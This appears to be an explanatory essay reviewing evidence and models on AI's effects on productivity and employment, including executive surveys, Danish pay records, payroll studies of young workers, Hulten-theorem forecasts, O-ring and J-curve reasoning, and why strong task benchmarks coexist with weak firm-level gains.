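In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, a share that had not grown. A company where AI raised profit by 0.1% counts the same as one where it raised profit by 20%, so the share could stay flat while the gains at those companies grew.

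For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly through the countries' central banks. Each executive chose one of five answers about how AI had changed the firm's sales per employee over the past three years, from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. Eighty-nine per cent chose "no impact", and more than 90% reported no impact on employment.

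Yotzov and colleagues counted a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, which gave an average rise in productivity of 0.29% over three years, or about 0.1% a year. Random sampling error adds little uncertainty. Even if everyone who reported an effect had chosen one of the two largest categories, the 95% interval for a simple random sample of this size would be about 0.23% to 0.35%.

The response categories add much more uncertainty. An executive who thinks AI raised sales per employee by 0.5% could reasonably tick "no impact", which counts as zero, or "small", which counts as 2.5%. If the firms in the "no impact" group had each gained 0.5%, the average would be 0.74%. If all the reported effects were small and typically 1% instead of 2.5%, the average would be about 0.12%.

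Yotzov and colleagues show that executives in their American and British panels have forecast their own firms' sales and employment accurately. That is a good reason to take them seriously as respondents, but it doesn't validate their estimates of AI's effect. A company's accounts eventually show whether its sales grew by 4%, but not whether AI contributed 0.3 points of that growth.

The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, nearly five times the gain they report so far, and to cut employment at their firms by 0.7%. American employees who answered the same question expect AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

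A second survey shows how much an executive's estimate depends on the question. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 734 American finance executives. Asked directly, the executives thought AI had raised output per worker that year by about 2%. They also estimated its effects on revenue and on employment separately, and those answers imply a gain of only about 0.6%.

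Baslandze and colleagues suggest that revenue lags behind real improvements and doesn't yet reflect better quality. That may be right, but METR's first trial with developers suggests another explanation, that people overestimate how much AI helps them. The survey can't separate the two, because either could lead respondents to give a high answer about output and a low one about revenue.

### Danish pay and hours

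With tax records, researchers don't have to rely on people's guesses. Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark to survey people in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are likely to affect early, including accountants, software developers, journalists and teachers. The late-2024 survey had 25,000 respondents at 7,000 workplaces. The researchers linked the answers to monthly records of each person's pay and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch.

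They then compared how earnings, hours and wages changed for adopters and similar non-adopters after chatbots arrived, a method called difference-in-differences. If adopters' pay rose by 8% and non-adopters' by 7%, the estimated effect would be one percentage point. The actual estimates for all three outcomes centred on zero, and the confidence intervals excluded average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users. An earlier version by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) had excluded effects larger than 1% and put the average time saved at 3%.

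Humlum and Vestergaard's study measures pay and hours rather than productivity, because the Danish data on firms' revenue ended in 2022. Economists still often cite it as evidence that AI hasn't raised productivity. If the 3% time saving made workers 3% more productive and employers passed a third of the gain on to them, pay would rise by 1%, which the 2026 confidence intervals don't exclude. Productivity could also rise without reducing recorded hours, because 85% of chatbot users said they used the time they saved for other work.

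The comparison between workplaces is also limited because about 40% of workers had used chatbots even where employers did nothing to promote them, compared with about 80% where employers actively promoted them. If the effect grows in proportion to the number of users, a difference of at most 2% between these workplaces would allow an effect of up to 5% from going from no users to everyone.

About 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI where employers did nothing to promote it, and about 17% where employers did. Adopters were also more likely to have changed occupation. Those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to change average earnings. Chatbots didn't necessarily cause these moves, because people who look for better jobs may also be more likely to try new tools.

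### Company accounts and national productivity

Company accounts show output more directly. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) compares how deeply large listed American companies had adopted AI with their revenue per employee from 2016 to 2025. Companies with deeper adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. AI could still have had an effect, because outside the technology sector, firms with less productive staff may have had more reason to adopt it. Revenue per employee can also change for unrelated reasons. For example, outsourcing a call centre reduces a company's headcount but not its revenue, so revenue per employee rises without anyone working faster.

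National statistics combine all firms, including new ones. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) found no break from recent levels in the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't account for. But in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the official data, the economist Alex Imas saw signs of gains from AI (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*). If executives are right that AI has added about 0.1% a year, the effect would be too small to detect reliably in national figures, which statisticians revise by more than that.

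### Jobs for young workers

The best-known employment study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work language models could help with or take over. The researchers did not know which employers used AI.

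The data showed no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% after November 2022 in the occupations more exposed to AI, while it grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed group (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap came from less hiring rather than more departures, and older workers had no comparable gap.

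A separate comparison of the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shows a gap of 18 percentage points for the same age group, with a 95% interval from about 11 to 25. When the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap shrinks to 9 points and the interval just includes zero. Either something else has hurt young graduates, or AI has hurt them because it is good at what universities teach. Some of the differences between occupations also began before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early indicators, not as an estimate of what AI caused.

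Other studies agree on part of this.

| Study | What it compares | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, United States | Occupations | Young workers' employment 19% behind in exposed jobs |
| Banque de France, October 2026 | Occupations | Permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed jobs, with no clear fall in total headcount |
| Statistics Canada, November 2026 | Occupations | No broad evidence that AI substantially cut hiring; youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure |
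| Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, United States | Firms | Junior employment fell sharply at adopters relative to other firms |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, Denmark | Both | Young workers lost ground in exposed jobs, but no more at adopting firms |

The two studies that compare firms disagree, possibly because they measure AI adoption differently. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, whose work the Stanford lab summarises, infer it from job advertisements, while Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers what their employers did. Searching for advertisements for people with AI skills may find firms that build AI products but miss firms that only bought chatbots for their staff.

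The Danish result is evidence against the simplest account, in which firms adopt chatbots and then stop hiring juniors, but it doesn't rule out every effect of AI. If an adopting firm wins customers from a rival without AI, the rival may be the one that cuts jobs. Comparing the two firms would then suggest that AI is good for employment even if total employment fell. Firms may also hire less now because they expect to use AI later.

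Layoff announcements are a poor substitute for these studies. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, but a company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. The count also leaves out jobs that firms never advertised, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the change.

### Gains that firm-level measures can miss

Most of these data are old by the standards of AI. The Danish records stop in December 2024, when the best models could handle programming tasks of less than an hour. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* answered before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and the later GPT-6 Astra, so their answers provide little evidence of what current systems do for a firm.

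The averages also include many people who barely use AI, so they describe the economy fairly but are a poor estimate of what heavy use can achieve. The executives themselves used AI for about 1.5 hours a week. If it doubled what someone achieved in those hours, their output over a 40-hour week would rise by less than 4%. Baslandze and colleagues found that the median large firm planned to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026, or about $21 a month. By contrast, researchers at OpenAI each run agents for a combined total of several full days every day.

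Better quality may not appear in the figures. If a support agent solves a customer's problem on the first call instead of the third, the customer benefits, but the company's sales may not rise that year.

Competition can also keep productivity gains from showing up in revenue. Suppose an accountant closes the books for 20 clients a month at $1,000 each, and AI lets the accountant serve 30. If rivals have the same tools and the price falls to $667, the accountant still brings in about $20,000 a month. Revenue per employee hasn't changed, although each client pays a third less. Yotzov and colleagues define productivity by the volume of sales, which should include the extra clients, but executives would have to separate volume from price when answering. National statistics include the gain only if statisticians record the fall in price.

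### Effects that firm-level measures can exaggerate

Executives seldom have a comparison group, so those who approved an AI budget have to imagine how the year would have gone without it. They also have a reason to hope the money was well spent. Allen notes that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Early on, when companies worried about security, leaders may have felt pressure not to report it, so part of a rise in reported adoption could come from people becoming more willing to disclose their use.

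Comparisons between firms have a different weakness, because adopters were often doing better to begin with. In the British data, Yotzov and colleagues found that larger, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use AI, as were firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025. AI may have caused some of that growth, but well-run firms also tend to try new technology first.

Suppose sales per employee grow by 5% a year at firms that adopt AI and by 2% at other firms. If the adopters were already growing by 5% a year before they bought any AI, its effect would be zero. A difference-in-differences estimate would still attribute the extra three points to AI, because the method assumes that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Researchers can test that assumption by checking whether the two groups grew at similar rates in the years before adoption, which requires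 records that go back further than most surveys of AI use.

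## How task results add up to a firm's output

Firms that adopt AI may already differ from those that don't, so economists also calculate what the savings on individual tasks should add up to. If AI makes the tasks that take up 40% of a job's hours five times as fast, those hours shrink to 8% of the original total. The other 60% stay the same, so the job takes 68% of the time it used to and the worker is 1.47 times as fast.

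Someone also has to check the AI's work. If that takes 10% of the original hours, total labour time rises to 78% of the original and the worker is only 1.28 times as fast. If a quarter of otherwise equal firms adopt the AI and the rest change nothing, each adopting firm saves 22% of its labour time, and the average across all firms falls by a quarter of that, or 5.5%.

A faster AI would hardly change the average saving, because even if it did its share of the job instantly, the worker would still need 70% of the original hours. Doubling the number of adopters would double the average saving to 11%. Benchmarks can help estimate how much of a job AI can do, but they provide little information about checking time and none about adoption. Saved hours become output only if the firm has other work for people to do and customers who will pay for it.

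### From exposed tasks to exposed jobs

To apply this arithmetic to real jobs, researchers need to know how much of each job AI could speed up. The best-known attempt, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023), counted a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time needed by at least half without lowering the quality. People and a language model judged the tasks listed in O*NET, and the researchers combined these judgments into a score for each occupation.

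The 50% rule makes scores easy to assign but discards information. If AI cuts the time for every task in one job by 45%, none of the tasks counts as exposed, although the worker saves 45% of the time. If AI halves the time for half of another job's tasks and doesn't affect the rest, that job is 50% exposed, but the worker saves only about 25% of the time.

Eloundou and colleagues did not try to distinguish tasks where AI helps a worker from those where it replaces one, and they warned that technical feasibility doesn't guarantee higher productivity or automation. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of how others have used the scores, points out that these warnings are often overlooked. The scores also describe what language models could do in early 2023, so they are now a poor guide to AI's limits.

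Newer measures draw on records of how people use AI. Anthropic estimates what share of a worker's day Claude could complete successfully, weighting each task by the time it takes and by Claude's success rate. People use Claude for only two of the nine tasks O*NET lists for data entry workers, but one of them is entering data, which fills most of the day, so the occupation ranks near the top. Microbiologists rank lower than a count of their tasks would suggest, because Claude covers half of the tasks but not the laboratory work that takes most of their time. This measure is closer to the 40% in the worked example, though it relies on Claude's own judgement of whether it succeeded.

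### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's forecast

Forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy vary widely. Markus' Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026) contrasts two of them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, projects growth of 10% to 20% a year, while the economist Daron Acemoglu expects a total of about 0.5% of additional growth over a decade.

Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978, describes how savings in one activity affect the whole economy. If an activity accounts for 2% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, overall productivity rises by about 2% × 10%, or 0.2%. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a forecast first released in 2024, Acemoglu (2025) applied the theorem to the tasks AI affects. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, split his calculation into four numbers that are multiplied together and replaced three of them.

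| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of exposed tasks where using AI would pay | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs on those tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The first column works out at about 0.07 percentage points a year and the second at 0.68.

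Three of Acemoglu's inputs are now out of date. The exposed share comes from the early-2023 scores. The 23% comes from a computer vision study that estimated how often automating a visual task would be worth the cost at the time. Language models are a different technology, and on Mercor's exercises Claude was far cheaper than the accountants. The 27% is the average from two early trials, one of support agents and one of professionals doing short writing tasks with ChatGPT. It is the hardest input to update because later trials have found effects ranging from large savings to a slowdown.

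Aghion and Bunel's replacement figures have problems too. Their 60% is a share of tasks, not of GDP, and it comes from a study that looked at the abilities jobs require rather than the tasks they contain. It probably includes many tasks on which AI saves much less than 40%. The 40% also draws on an exercise in which programmers wrote a simple web server, and Acemoglu had left that exercise out as too narrow. Putting the 27% back in place of the 40% lowers their estimate from 0.68 points a year to 0.46, which is still more than six times Acemoglu's.

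Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's framework but adds a timeline for adoption, modelled on how earlier technologies spread. Acemoglu's own estimate has changed little. In June 2026 he expected a gain of roughly 0.55% over the decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). This is below the 0.7% in the table because he expects later gains to come from tasks that are harder for AI to learn, where success depends on context and is difficult to measure. The weak results on choosing research proposals are consistent with that view, but they don't justify keeping the other inputs at their 2023 levels.

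### What happens if the savings are much larger

In November 2025, Anthropic made a similar calculation using far larger time savings. Claude estimated from 100,000 conversations that it had cut the time tasks took by about 80%. With savings of that size, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year if every American firm adopted the AI of that time over ten years. Total factor productivity would grow by an extra 1.1 points or so a year, about 15 times Acemoglu's figure.

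The 80% figure leaves out any time people spent checking or repairing the work after the conversation. Anthropic noted that randomised trials had typically found smaller savings, and in January 2026 it multiplied the savings by Claude's success rate on each task. The estimate fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for conversations in its app and 1.0 for requests from other companies' software.

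The original estimate of 1.8 points a year is also less solid than its reappearance in the January report suggests. That report used a million conversations but counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times, a cut-off Anthropic chose because it reproduced the earlier result. Counting rarer tasks would have raised the estimate to about 5 points a year.

Hulten's theorem is also only reliable for small changes. When a task becomes five times faster, the result depends on whether people can make use of five times as much of it. Anthropic tested this with a formula that, for the job in the worked example before any checking, gives

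speed-up = (0.4 × 5^ρ + 0.6)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 1, the formula becomes 5^0.4.

| σ | Speed-up in the example | Anthropic's estimate for the economy, before allowing for failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (tasks need one another) | 1.47 | 0.7 to 0.9 points a year |
| 1 (the standard calculation) | 1.90 | 1.8 points a year |
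| 1.5 (tasks can replace one another) | 2.12 | 2.2 to 2.6 points a year |

At 0.5, the formula gives the same 1.47 as adding up the hours. The standard calculation gives more because it assumes that workers keep spending 40% of their time on the faster tasks and that the extra results are useful. That may be true for a salesperson who can contact more customers, but it is unlikely for a teacher, who has no use for five times as many lessons.

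### When one weak step limits the whole

A mistake in one task can also ruin the others, a form of dependence the formula leaves out. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a model of this after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In the model, a product's quality is the quality of all its steps multiplied together.

Suppose a product takes ten steps and people get each one right 99% of the time, so about 90% of the products are good. An AI takes over a step that used 5% of the hours, does it with no human labor, and gets it right 90% of the time. The share of good products drops to about 82%, and the number of good products per hour of work falls by about 4%. Counting only the hours saved would suggest a gain of about 5%.

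*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds that a worker who hands over one task can spend more time on the others. If a job has four equal tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time the worker gives it, handing one to AI gives each of the other three a third more time. Together, those three become 2.37 times as good. The firm gains if the AI does its task at more than 42% of the worker's original quality. At 40%, the final product is 5% worse than before, and at 45% it is 7% better.

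The assumption about quality is generous, since few reports get a third better with a third more time. But the example shows how steady progress on a benchmark could leave a firm unaffected for years and then affect it suddenly. Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may need to automate several tasks together before automating any of them is profitable, and that workers' income can rise under partial automation because the tasks they still do become more valuable. They conclude that when tasks depend on one another, exposure scores, which add tasks up, exaggerate how many workers AI will displace.

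Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea of weak links to the whole economy. In their model every task is essential, so the scarcest task limits total output, however much machines produce in the others. They estimate that if American businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks already automated in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even with the machines improving as fast as they did. This suggests that AI will do more for growth by taking on new kinds of work than by getting better at what it already does well, though a rising benchmark score often measures only the latter.

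One weakness of Jones and Tonetti's historical evidence is that they used ChatGPT's Deep Research to identify which tasks had been automated in each year, a measurement they call "heroic". They forecast that growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern, but will become explosive around 2060 if AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links, which economists treat as a lasting constraint. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also expects growth to accelerate once the vast majority of weak links have gone, so someone who expects AI to learn the remaining tasks soon can accept the whole model and still forecast rapid growth.

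### When firms redesign the work

Adding up tasks can also give too low a figure, because the calculation takes today's jobs as fixed. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps that firms can group in different ways. AI can carry out several neighbouring steps in a row without a person in between.

Suppose a process has six steps, AI can do all but the third, and a person spends ten minutes checking each time the AI hands work back. The AI does steps one and two, a person checks them and does step three, and the AI does the last three steps, which a person also checks. If a new model can do step three, the firm saves the time a person spent on that step and one ten-minute check. The firm may even gain by giving the AI a step that a person does better, because this avoids an extra check. The gain from a better model can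 therefore be much larger than the newly automated step's share of working hours would suggest.

Job redesign also makes it harder to infer AI's effects from wage data. If a firm responds to AI by splitting one job into two specialised ones, wages may rise because of the specialisation. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that studies assuming jobs haven't changed can mistake a negative effect of AI for a positive one, or the reverse.

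Electricity is the usual example of how long redesign takes. Early factories ran all their machines from one central shaft, and owners who switched to electric power kept that layout at first. As Aghion and Bunel recount, large gains came only in the 1910s, about 30 years after the invention, when small motors let each machine run on its own and factories could arrange them in the order of the work.

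Aghion and Bunel apply the same 30-year delay to machine learning, which became prominent in the 1990s, and expect gains within a few years of 2024. Counting from ChatGPT's launch instead would put the gains in the 2050s, so the comparison is better evidence that firms need to reorganise than of when they will finish. Aghion and Bunel calculate that AI would add 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth if its eventual gains match those from computers in the United States, or 1.3 if they match those from electricity in Europe. Neither their calculation nor Acemoglu's includes AI that speeds up research and so leads to new products.

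### The productivity J-curve

A firm's measured productivity can fall while it reorganises. Suppose 100 employees produce goods worth $10 million a year, and the firm assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. Output falls to $9 million with the same payroll, so measured productivity drops by 10%. If the new design is worth $1 million, the employees have produced as much as before, but the firm's accounts don't record the design as an asset, as they would a new building.

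A year later all 100 are back at their usual work and produce $10.5 million. Measured productivity is 17% higher than the year before, but only 5% above where it started. Part of that 5% is a return on the $1 million design, which the accounts also leave out of the firm's inputs. Plotted over time, the dip and later rise look like a J.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimated that counting such hidden investment in computer hardware and software would have put American productivity 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017. An earlier version (2018) found that the effect of AI at that time was "small but growing".

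The J-curve is hard to disprove, because hidden investment and a technology that doesn't work would both result in low productivity. But the hidden output can't exceed what firms divert to unrecorded investment. The median large firm in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues planned to spend $258 per employee on AI in 2026. If it spent ten times that on unrecorded reorganisation, and each employee produced $200,000 a year, the hidden output would be about 1.3%. If it spent the same amount on reorganisation as on AI, the figure would be 0.13%. A typical firm's J-curve is therefore probably shallow so far, though it could be much deeper for the heaviest users of AI.

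There are some signs that productivity growth is picking up. Syverson (2026) reports that American output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. If that continued for ten years, income per person would be 7% higher than at the old rate. But the acceleration began when investment in AI was still small, so AI is unlikely to have started it.

Syverson also checked whether productivity growth had risen more in industries that use more AI. It had, but the pattern was weak enough to be due to chance. The correlation more than doubles without retail, which uses little AI but saw a large rise in productivity growth. Syverson acknowledges that leaving retail out is risky, since dropping the one industry that doesn't fit can make almost any pattern look convincing.

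Other economists read the same upturn differently. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote that the take-off was finally visible, while Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo saw no sign of AI in the data, according to Fortune. Output grew about two percentage points faster than employment in 2025, but The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026) points out that this has happened in nearly a third of years since 1950.

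### Why strong task scores coexist with weak firm effects

These theories suggest four explanations, which predict different things.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks overstate ability at work | AI often fails on real assignments, and even willing users gain little |
| Adoption is slow | Gains are large where people use AI heavily and small on average |
| Statistics miss the gains | Direct measures of quality and volume improve before revenue or GDP does |
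| Remaining human tasks are the constraint | Individual tasks speed up a lot, but work piles up at the steps people still do |

OpenAI's internal success rates and the code that passed automatic tests but not human review are strong evidence that benchmarks overstate ability on long assignments. In a 2023 trial with 758 consultants, which Imas summarises, those using GPT-4 were 25% faster than those without AI on tasks within the model's abilities, but did 19 percentage points worse on tasks beyond its abilities. A firm that can't tell which tasks AI can do could lose much of its gain. But overstated ability can't fully explain the gap between benchmark results and a firm's output, because AI helped support agents when language models did badly on benchmarks.

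Slow adoption fits the small average gains that firms report well. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported an average productivity gain of 0.29% over three years. If every adopter saved 22% of its labour time, as in the worked example, about one firm in 76 adopting AI would produce that average. Far more firms than that say they use AI, so most of them must use it lightly or save much less than 22%.

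The evidence on heavy users is less favourable to this explanation. Danish workers who used chatbots every day earned no more than similar workers who didn't, and large American companies that had adopted AI more deeply did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. Imas describes two sets of randomised experiments that measured the effects on businesses. When researchers gave Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 assistant, average revenue and profit didn't clearly change, but businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15%, while weaker ones did 8% to 10% worse. In the other set, customer-service chatbots raised sales by 16%, although some of those sales may have come from competitors. Access to AI can therefore raise a business's sales, but it isn't enough on its own.

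Statistics miss some gains. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI support reduced radiologists' readings of breast scans by 44% and increased the number of cancers found from 262 to 338. National accounts may record the saved labour, but they have no good way to value the additional cancers found early. Statistics can also overstate gains. The number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell, so a count of titles would exaggerate what readers gained. Poor measurement is a weak explanation for the Danish results, because employers can record hours and pay without valuing what workers produce.

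The idea that the remaining human tasks limit a firm's output has the most support in software. In three trials with nearly 5,000 developers, those with an AI assistant completed 26% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. The share of builds (attempts to assemble a working program) that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points. More changes and more failed builds leave people with more to review. Inside Anthropic, the amount of code has grown far more than the pace of progress. Some of the extra code may be of little use, but a shortage of computing power, or of people to choose experiments and judge results, could also explain part of the difference.

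This constraint is hard to distinguish from slow adoption, because a firm whose reviewers are already overloaded has little reason to buy more AI. An experiment could separate the two by giving some teams AI, some additional reviewers, and some both. If AI raised finished output much more in the teams that also had additional reviewers, human review would be the constraint. If AI raised output just as much without them, firms that haven't adopted it are probably missing gains they could have now.
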